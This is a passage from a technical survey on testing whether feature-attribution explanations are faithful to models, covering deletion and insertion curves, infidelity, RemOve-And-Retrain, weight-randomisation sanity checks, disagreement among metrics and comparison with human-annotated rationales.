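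Deletion and insertion curves test a ranking of features instead of a single highlight. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, removed the pixels of an image step by step, starting with the highest-ranked, and plotted the model's score. They then did the reverse, adding the highest-ranked pixels first to a blurred copy of the image. If $S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ features,

$$\text{deletion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}s(x^{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}s(x^{S_k})$$

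The deletion and insertion values are each the average height of that test's curve. A good ranking makes the model's score drop sharply early in the deletion test and recover early in the insertion test, so the deletion value should be low and the insertion value high. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to keep human judgement out of the test, since a model may recognise a car by the road beneath it.

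Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), treats an attribution as a forecast. Someone subtracts a random change $I$ from the input. The attribution $\phi$ forecasts that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, the sum of each feature's attribution times its change. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

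A score of zero is perfect. Many existing attribution methods are optimal for some choice of random changes to the input, so whoever chooses the changes can determine, knowingly or not, which method scores best.

### One explanation under two rules

An example model has two yes/no features, $a$ and $b$, both active in the case being explained. The explanation is "feature $a$". Under an OR rule, the model returns 1 if at least one feature is active, and under an AND rule, only if both are.

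| Rule | Full input | Only $a$ kept | $a$ removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ OR $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (perfect) | 0 (worst) |
| $a$ AND $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (perfect) |

Under the OR rule, $a$ is sufficient but not necessary for the decision, while under the AND rule it is necessary but not sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines these two properties separately. For instance, a set of features is $\epsilon$-sufficient if the model's average output with those features fixed stays within $\epsilon$ of the original output. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a highlight usually isn't labelled with the property it is supposed to have.

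Reporting both scores helps only partly. The explanation "$a$ and $b$" gets perfect scores under either rule, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1, but it doesn't show which rule the model uses. A refused applicant with heavy debts and a short employment history has to fix both problems if the model refuses anyone with either one, but she can fix just one if it refuses only people with both.

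Infidelity can distinguish the two rules, depending on which changes the test makes. Suppose the test removes $a$, $b$ or both, with equal probability. Under the OR rule, the score falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively, and the attribution with the lowest infidelity is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. Under the AND rule, it falls by 1 each time, and the best attribution is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. Neither attribution predicts the falls exactly, and the infidelity is $\tfrac19$ in both cases. Shapley values are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ under both rules, with an infidelity of $\tfrac16$. If the test removes only one feature at a time, the attribution with zero infidelity for the OR rule is $(0,0)$, just as the beak and the tail both got zero importance when either was enough to recognise the bird.

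### When the altered input is unlike any real one

This example assumes that the model can handle a missing feature, but most models were never trained on inputs with missing features. A network trained on whole photographs may respond unpredictably to a photograph with parts greyed out, so its output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network, trained on photographs with the same kind of damage, reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived,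 but the first network could not use it, so its fall in accuracy exaggerated the importance of the removed pixels.

Altering an image can also create evidence that was not in the original. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored region happens to be oval, the model may classify it as a balloon with high confidence. They therefore started the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

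*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easy the problem is to exploit. Someone can add a component that recognises whether the model has received a full text, a highlight alone or a text with its highlight removed, and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On reports of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's score for correct answers on ordinary texts stayed at 58.2 out of 100. Comprehensiveness depends on how a model treats texts with words removed, which in this case had almost nothing to do with how it treated ordinary texts.

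### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damaged inputs familiar. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has three steps:

1. Apply the attribution method to every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

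"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests how well explanations rank pixels by importance. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from each image, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. The paper repeats this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, on three collections of photographs, and trains five networks on each altered dataset. For comparison, it also removes random pixels and pixels that an edge filter selected.

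Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random at every level, although they had seemed to work without retraining. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that blocks negative signals passing back through the network. SmoothGrad did not help either, but two related methods did far better than random removal. One squares the sensitivities from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

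These results seem to count strongly against some of the most popular methods, but they depend on whether accuracy after retraining is evidence about the original network. Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to try to show that it is. They generated 16 features, only four of which were informative about the outcome, and used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly over the first 12, but with retraining it held until they reached the informative four. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly made a bad ranking look good.

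The formula for the data suggests that the original model relied on the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contain the same large noise term, and a model fitted to all of them uses the 12 as suppressor variables, to cancel the noise in the four informative features. Its accuracy therefore falls when the 12 are removed. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so retraining hides the original model's reliance on the other 12. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information on the outcome, but not which features the original model used.

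The same thing happens when features duplicate each other. Suppose a lender records income twice, from the application form and from a payslip, and its model uses only the form. A correct explanation names the form. Once the experimenter removes that field and retrains, the new model uses the payslip instead and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct explanation the same score as one that names an irrelevant field. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide importance. They suggest removing larger and larger shares of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. But a faithful ranking would put the payslip near the bottom, because the original model ignores it, so the drop would come only after nearly every other feature had been removed. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features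 of a dataset more than how well it describes a particular model.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap, from which the new network may recognise the bird. Randomly placed gaps give no such clue, which may be partly why random removal beat the three basic methods.

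The shape of the gaps also affects ROAR scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. A retrained network was still 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels uses the model, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

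Song and colleagues then blurred ordinary attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. For ROAD, a later version of the test designed to keep the gaps from revealing the answer, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the improvements were small, and all the experiments used images, where neighbouring pixels tend to carry the same information. Still, the results suggest that the two winning methods may also have succeeded because they tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image, a difference Hooker and colleagues had noticed.

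Song and colleagues also give a non-image example. The two features are the results of separate coin tosses, and the outcome is the result of the first toss. A method that always names the first feature, whatever the model does, contains no information about the model. It still gets the best possible ROAR score, because the outcome can't be predicted once that feature is removed.

### What to put in the gap

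The alternative to retraining is to choose a better replacement value. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices, which include zero, the population average, a random draw from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions even for the simplest model.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income in tens of thousands of pounds and adding their years in employment. One applicant earns £30,000 and has worked for five years. Replacing her income with zero lowers the score by 6, and replacing her employment with zero lowers it by 5, so a ranking that puts income first does better in the deletion test. Now suppose the average applicant earns £25,000 and has worked for two years. Replacing her income with the average lowers the score by 1, and replacing her employment with the average lowers it by 3, so the opposite ranking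 does better. As in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, a test favours attribution methods that use the same replacement as the test.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for linear models, the way the tester replaces features affects which explanation methods get the best deletion scores. If the replacement is zero, the best methods multiply each weight by the feature's value. These include integrated gradients with a zero reference, RISE and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the paper reports that the best methods rank features by weight alone, as plain gradients do. The printed result has the direction wrong, because such noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so disturbing the features with the largest weights first raises the model's score instead of lowering it. The result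 holds if the tester subtracts the noise. The best order depends only on the weights in both cases, so the paper's main conclusion stands.

They also measured the effect on real networks. Their 11 replacements included zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the average colour of the dataset or of the image itself, shuffled pixels, and patterns with scrambled frequencies. In one experiment, they used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, a widely used image network. The ranking changed greatly depending on the replacement. With nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, they found the same instability in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

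Insertion looked more dependable. Over 14,000 explanations for ResNet50, its rankings changed much less, although they were somewhat less steady for the transformer. But the insertion test begins with an image made only of replacement values, and about 80% of the score came from images that were far from anything in the training data, as measured by the network's internal representation. Picard and colleagues suspect that insertion gives the best scores to whichever method most quickly makes the images resemble the training data. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from fairly normal images. Other researchers had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a steadier measure, but its rankings also varied with the replacement.

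A good replacement removes the information in a region without making the image strange. None of the 11 replacements did both, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger images. Some did not remove the information properly, since ResNet50 sometimes predicted a class with high confidence when given an image consisting only of the replacement.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model keeps the input similar to the tested model's training data, but it can also put back the information the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. A correct explanation marks the snow. When the snow is removed, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow, so the prediction hardly changes and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Loan data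 have the same problem. If an applicant's other details nearly determine her postcode, a realistic replacement will be much the same postcode, and the model's score will barely change even if it depends heavily on postcode.

Picard and colleagues propose constructing a separate replacement image for each network, such that the network's final layer receives zeros. These replacements removed more information than existing ones while keeping the altered images closer to the training data. This is a better compromise, but it does not establish that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct. The search for a replacement image also may not find the best one.

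### Models that learn with parts missing

A developer can avoid the problem by training the model from the start on text with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers. During training, a program replaces a random share of the words, from none to all of them, with a mask symbol, and the model learns to reconstruct them. It also learns to treat the symbol as missing information. An auditor can then test a highlight by masking the highlighted words, because the model was trained on such gaps throughout.

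Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used between two and 16 times as much computing power. The model also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts, so the comparison does not isolate how much training with masks lowers performance, but it does suggest that any loss is tolerable.

Training a model on randomly masked text gives some assurance that a change in its output comes from the missing words and not from the damage to the text, but it has limits. It doesn't help a lender whose existing model learned only from complete applications. It also doesn't distinguish OR from AND. Testing an explanation might mean hiding every word about debt and leaving the rest intact, a pattern that random masking rarely produces. And a model that has learned to reconstruct hidden words can infer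 some of them from context, so masking a word may change the output little even if the model was using it.

### Randomising the model instead

A different kind of test changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything a trained network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so a method that explains the network should produce a different map when those weights are replaced with random numbers. The test can randomize all the layers at once, one after another until all are random, or a single layer while the rest stay intact. A companion test compares the maps for a normal network with those for a network trained on shuffled labels.

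For a linear model with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is $(w_1,w_2)$, so it passes automatically. Some popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, recounts that the maps from guided backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM hardly depended on the network's weights or its training data. Such maps can look sharp and convincing because they trace the outlines in the picture, much like an edge filter. ROAR did not expose this weakness. On one of its three collections, photographs of birds, squared and variance-based versions of guided backpropagation scored best, which is consistent with the objection that methods can score well on ROAR by finding the bird.

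Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the experimenter randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. The second paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as did the plain gradient method. It highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

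A failed check can result from the pictures as well as the method. A pass shows only that the map responds to the weights, so a method that reversed every correct ranking would pass as easily as the correct method.

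## Why tests of faithfulness disagree

The explanation that scores best on one test of faithfulness often does not score best on another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which two tests rank four explanations of why a network classified a one-line film review as positive. The first test, sufficiency, measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the top-ranked words. The second measures the share of words that must be deleted, in order of rank, before the decision flips. LIME came last on sufficiency and first on the deletion test, while the reverse was true of word omission, a method that deletes one word at a time and records the change.

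Someone choosing between LIME and word omission needs to know which faithfulness test to trust, but Dembinsky and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on this. Researchers have therefore started evaluating the tests themselves.

### Do the tests give consistent results?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychology. A questionnaire must give consistent scores to measure anything well, though consistency doesn't prove it measures the right thing. They trained a network on small photographs in ten classes and applied four attribution methods and an edge filter to 10,000 test images. They then measured how consistently each test of faithfulness ranked the five kinds of map from one image to the next. The best result was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers often treat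 anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

This result is less damaging than it looks. Psychologists want raters to agree because they are rating the same person, whereas each image is a different case. SHAP may describe the network better on a frog than on a truck, and a perfect test would then rank the methods differently on the two images. But the result does mean that a method chosen for its average score may be unreliable for explaining a single decision.

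The averages conflicted too. Tomsett and colleagues ran the deletion test and its reverse, which removes the least relevant pixels first and should make confidence fall slowly. When they replaced pixels with the average colour, multiplying the gradient by the input ranked first on the deletion test and last on the reverse. The edge filter, which does not use the network, was among the best on the reverse test. It gives low ranks to large plain areas, such as sky, and painting over these removes little that the network could use.

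*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) examines how tests respond to changes in the image or the network. A tiny change that leaves the predicted class the same should hardly affect a test's scores, and a change that overturns the prediction should lower them. The paper rates each test from 0 to 1 on how well it meets both requirements. On ImageNet, pixel flipping, a version of the deletion test, got 0.698, and faithfulness correlation got 0.480. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of pixels and checks whether each group's total attribution tracks the change in the network's output.

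Faithfulness correlation does especially badly on one component of the mark. After a harmless change, it gave an explanation method the same rank as before only about a third of the time, which is no better than ranking the three methods at random. Pixel flipping kept the same rank about 71% of the time.

The requirement that scores fall after a disruptive change is harder to defend. If someone scrambles the network's weights and runs the explanation method again, the new explanation may describe the scrambled network accurately. For example, the gradient of a linear model is exact whatever the weights are, so a perfect test of faithfulness would not give it a lower score after scrambling.

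### Do they prefer better explanations?

A test can be consistent without measuring faithfulness. Checking whether it does requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues admit that this is a paradox while people still dispute how to measure faithfulness. They assumed that an explanation from a real method is nearly always more faithful than random numbers, and counted how often each test rated the real explanation as more faithful. They also proved that if the assumption holds with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the result is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

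For BERT, a widely used language model, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation above random numbers in 76.7% of pairs, and sufficiency did so in 73.6%. The worst of the six tests, which checks only whether deleting the top word flips the decision, did so in 8.1%. Deleting one word rarely flips the decision, so most pairs tie on this test, and the low figure does not mean that it usually rated the random numbers higher.

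Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency on this evidence. However, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that normalised versions of the two metrics gave the real explanation the better score only 39.4% and 34.9% of the time. Versions that also use the size of each word's attribution reached 52.9% and 46.2%. The studies use different formulas and some different datasets, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the recommendation isn't safe to apply everywhere.

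The comparison may also favour comprehensiveness unfairly. One of the "real" methods, word omission, ranks words by how much confidence the model loses without them, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, suspect the same problem in their own results. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with three types of model. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output.

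One of their tests, the faithfulness estimate, is the correlation between a method's attributions and the changes in output from altering the features. They grouped the results by the models' accuracy and by whether the models had decided the cases correctly. Feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 in these groups, Kernel SHAP between 0.21 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50. On selectivity, a deletion score from 0 to 1, the three methods' averages never differed by more than 0.05 within a group. So feature ablation was far ahead on the first test but no better than the others on the second. Feature ablation computes its attributions by altering features and measuring the change in output, so if the faithfulness estimate alters each feature in the same way, the correlation is 1 by construction.

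Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used logistic regression, a model simple enough to have a known explanation. Each feature's weight times its value gives its contribution to the log-odds, relative to a reference of zero. The researchers started with these correct explanations and shuffled them among a growing share of the cases. A good test should give steadily worse scores as more cases are paired with another case's explanation.

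Only one of the three tests gave scores that fell steadily as more cases were shuffled. It was a version of deletion, which measures the model's performance as features are removed in order of rank. Another test measures how closely a set of explanations resembles the sets from other methods. Its scores barely changed until half the cases had been shuffled, and a bad method would score well on it if most of the others were bad in the same way. The third test was the prediction gap on important features (PGI), the average change in output when random noise is added to the $k$ top-ranked features. Its scores did not fall steadily.

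PGI also depends on $k$, which nobody has a principled way to choose. On a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare versions of integrated gradients with different reference inputs. One version scored best for $k$ up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested attribution methods on models that had no pattern to learn. They generated strings of 20 words or punctuation marks, gave them random labels, and trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, ten times each. The models did no better than chance, so an attribution method should not have favoured any position in the string. In BERT, the plain gradient method showed the strongest preference for particular positions. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum, it scored 0.39 to 0.53 across the three datasets, and the other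 five methods scored 0.11 to 0.37.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal this. For BERT, both were within 0.03 of zero for all six methods. In a sense the scores were right, since no single mark had much effect on the model's output. But zero is an excellent result for sufficiency and a terrible one for comprehensiveness, and neither score identified the most biased method. Kamp and colleagues suggest using the two scores to check the model instead, because values near zero correctly indicated that it had learned no useful pattern.

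### A test as three choices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many of these tests disagree because they ask different questions. They describe a test by three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

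where $\nu$ selects the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging.

Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison and the deletion test averages over many, but both give an explanation a better score when removing features lowers the model's confidence. PGI counts a rise in confidence the same as a fall. Removing a feature that was lowering confidence therefore counts for the explanation under PGI but against it under comprehensiveness.

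Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in this form and sorted them into three families:

| Family | What a good explanation must do | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track changes in the score | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the features it names moves the score | comprehensiveness, deletion averaged over steps, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The features it names keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it alone | sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

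They then took one test from each family and proved that any two of these tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features that returns 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features left, the model returns 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. Here are three attributions, with the best result on each test in italics. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features as the highlight.

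| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | *0* | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | *13* | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | *19* |

A different attribution scores best on each test. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single feature, but its top two features are nearly useless on their own. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially unusual.

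The number 19 appears twice because removing features 3 and 4 leaves the same input as keeping only 1 and 2. In general, the comprehensiveness of a highlight equals the sufficiency score of everything outside it. A highlight therefore does well on comprehensiveness when the rest of the input can't support the decision, but that doesn't directly show whether the highlight can.

The proof covers three of the 28 possible pairs among the eight tests. It shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real models.

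### Concept, error or missing claim

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreement, which can occur together. People may have competing concepts of faithfulness. They may agree on what to measure but measure it with error. Or, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, they may agree that an explanation must be accurate about the model but not have settled what the explanation claims.

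Measurement error can't explain every disagreement, because the tests disagree even in the four-feature example, where every score is exact. It probably does explain some, and those should shrink with more samples or better replacement values. Faithfulness correlation ranked methods no more consistently than chance after harmless changes, which looks like noise. Tomsett and colleagues think their rankings conflicted partly because painting over pixels with the average colour fails to remove an edge properly.

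Barr and colleagues' result for PGI looks like measurement error too, but PGI may have accurately measured something different from what the correct explanations gave. In a logistic regression, adding noise to a continuous feature changes the output roughly in proportion to the feature's weight, and the weights are the same for every case. PGI therefore measures which features the model is sensitive to, whereas the correct explanations in that experiment gave each feature's contribution in a particular case. Shuffling the explanations doesn't change how often each feature is named overall, so the average PGI should hardly change.

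The form of explanations is another reason to think they lack a definite claim, which they need in order to be accurate. A highlight doesn't specify whether its features were necessary or sufficient, and an attribution could be a forecast of what happens when features change, or only a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues credit Jacovi and Goldberg with an earlier version of this idea, which would judge an explanation by the causal story that people read into it.

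If this reading is right, tests that measure the same property should agree more than tests that measure different ones. Tomsett and colleagues' figures give some support. Scores from two versions of the deletion test that differed only in replacement colour had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. Scores from the deletion test and a test that alters one pixel at a time had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34. But these are correlations across images, and some images are easier to disrupt whichever pixels are replaced first, which may inflate the higher figures. A better check would compare how often tests from the same family rank explanations alike with how often tests from different families do, across all three families.

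The argument that the tests don't reflect rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight tests judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. But the framework includes only tests that work this way. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal steps would use other evidence, and might call attention weights faithful because they report an actual step of the computation. That person could agree with others about what a highlight claims and still reject a removal test as the way to check it. A survey of removal tests can't rule out this kind of disagreement about what faithfulness means.

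The missing claim seems to best explain why the eight tests themselves disagree, with measurement error adding to the disagreement. Tomsett and colleagues advise developers to use several tests instead of one, which is sensible for finding faults. Averaging the results makes less sense, because a mean of sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures neither. It would be better to state what the explanation claims and then choose the test, an approach Shanklin and colleagues try on the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants.

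### Tests the framework leaves out

The framework assumes a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR and tests that randomise a network's weights. ROAR may instead disagree with other tests because its scores can reflect the data more than the original model.

Shanklin and colleagues also set aside free-text explanations, where tests disagree at least as visibly. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two tests that judge whether a written explanation is faithful. On a set of common-sense questions, the tests disagreed in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the language model, and in 48% on average. A written explanation can be more specific than a highlight, for example by stating that the debts alone would have been enough for a refusal. But "because of your debts" is as ambiguous as a highlight on the same words.

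*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends Chan and colleagues' check to written explanations. It edits what a model has stored, so the experimenter knows the basis of an answer and does not have to guess which explanation is better. If a model's stored information that Rihanna is a singer leads it to answer that she is not a researcher, a good test should score an explanation that gives her occupation as singer higher than one that gives another occupation.

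## Comparison with the reasons human experts give

Removal tests keep human judgement out of the evaluation, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. Many benchmarks instead score an explanation by how closely it matches the reasons people marked for the decision.

### Scoring by overlap

ERASER contains human highlights for all seven of its datasets, which include film reviews, questions about short passages and reports of medical trials. DeYoung and colleagues compare a model's highlights with the human ones in three ways.

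The first way counts words. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the model found. The F1 score combines them. Suppose a lawyer marks ten words in a court file, "the court adjourned the hearing six times in nine years". A method marks nine words, starting at "hearing" and running three words past the end of the lawyer's highlight. They share six words, so precision is 6/9, recall is 6/10 and

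$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 0.667\times 0.6}{0.667+0.6}\approx 0.63$$

The second way compares whole passages. It divides the number of words the two highlights share by the number of words in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result exceeds 0.5. Here the result is 6/13, or 0.46, so the method gets no credit. If its nine-word highlight had started one word earlier, the result would have been 7/12, or 0.58, which counts as a match. The third way is for attributions, which rank words instead of selecting them. It lowers the cut-off for a highlight step by step and summarises how precision changes as recall rises.

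A high score on any of these measures shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful or useful. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) points out that an explanation of why a post is misleading may convince readers without stopping them from sharing the post.

A low score is also hard to interpret because it depends on how the annotators understood their task. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* that few projects ask annotators to mark all the evidence, and most ask only for enough to support the label. If five sentences in a review each show that the reviewer hated the film, an annotator may mark two and stop. A method that marks all five then has a precision of 0.4, even though none of them is irrelevant.

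### Faithfulness scores for human highlights

If human highlights correctly explained a model's decisions, they should score well on tests of faithfulness. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) checked this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* by calculating the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human highlights across six datasets and four kinds of model. They reversed the sufficiency score so that 1 is the best result on both measures.

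The human highlights often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT and the most accurate of the four models overall, their comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5, and their sufficiency was lower than for much simpler models on five of the six datasets.

Part of that second result may come from the formula for sufficiency. Suppose a weak model gives its decision a probability of 0.6 on the full text and 0.5 on an empty one. Even an empty highlight then has a sufficiency of 0.9, because the probability fell by only 0.1. If a better model's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the empty highlight scores 0.51. Carton and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the scores so that an empty highlight always gets 0. After this correction, the results still varied widely between datasets.

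Individual cases show that a low score can be due to either the annotator or the model. In one Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. The model could still classify the comment as a personal attack from the remaining text, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In another case, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" in the next. The annotator sensibly marked those words as the contradiction, but their sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's failure to learn the expected rule, though two isolated words are also unlike the sentences it was trained on.

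They also tested RoBERTa's accuracy when it was given only the human highlights. On four of the six datasets it was more accurate than with the full texts, in some cases only after retraining on highlights. The people had evidently marked good evidence in those datasets. A human highlight can therefore be a good reason for a decision but a poor description of how a particular model reached it.

### An answer key from the task

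In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) tried to obtain an answer key that does not depend on annotators' opinions about reasons. They started with question-answering datasets that record where in a short passage each answer appears. The model must decide whether the passage contains an answer to the question. The key is the sentence containing the answer, since without it the passage does not answer the question.

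The benchmark uses only passages where the model correctly decides that there is an answer, because the key cannot explain a wrong decision. It also supplies the models, so that developers cannot improve an explanation method's score simply by applying it to a more accurate model.

On Wikipedia passages, with one of the two models, the gradient method picked the right sentence 91% of the time, compared with 70% for LIME, 66% for SHAP and 25% for random choice. Rychener and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP with only 100 altered texts per passage. They estimated that LIME's usual 5,000 would have taken close to 200 days, so the ranking partly reflects their limited computing time.

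They checked the key with removal tests. For the second model, keeping only the answer sentence lowered the probability of a "yes" by an average of 0.03, so that sentence was nearly always sufficient. Removing it lowered the probability by an average of 0.62. Since this model's probability either stayed the same or fell from 1 to 0, it must have still answered "yes" in about 38% of the passages without the supposedly essential sentence. Other text in those passages was enough for a "yes", so a method that highlights that text may well be right. The key does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it still records what the model should use, which can differ from what it does use.

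### Ten human rights cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* is valuable because it compares removal scores with expert verdicts for the same classifier. The researchers collected 1,573 cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and 1,573 in which it found none. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts, to distinguish the two groups. It achieved an F1 score of 0.77, which here measures how well it classified the cases, not overlap.

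They then tested two ways of extracting highlights. The first, MaRC, searches for a few connected passages that preserve the model's decision when they are the only input and undermine it when they are removed. The second, ISR, runs seven scoring methods on each case, including LIME, integrated gradients, attention and a random one. It tries highlights of different lengths and keeps the combination of method and length whose highlight changes the output most when removed.

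The first two scores in the table use the rescaling Carton and colleagues recommend, so higher is better. The last column comes from the ten cases an expert judged.

| Highlights | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 from highlights alone | Sets that failed both expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | not judged |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 7 of 10 |

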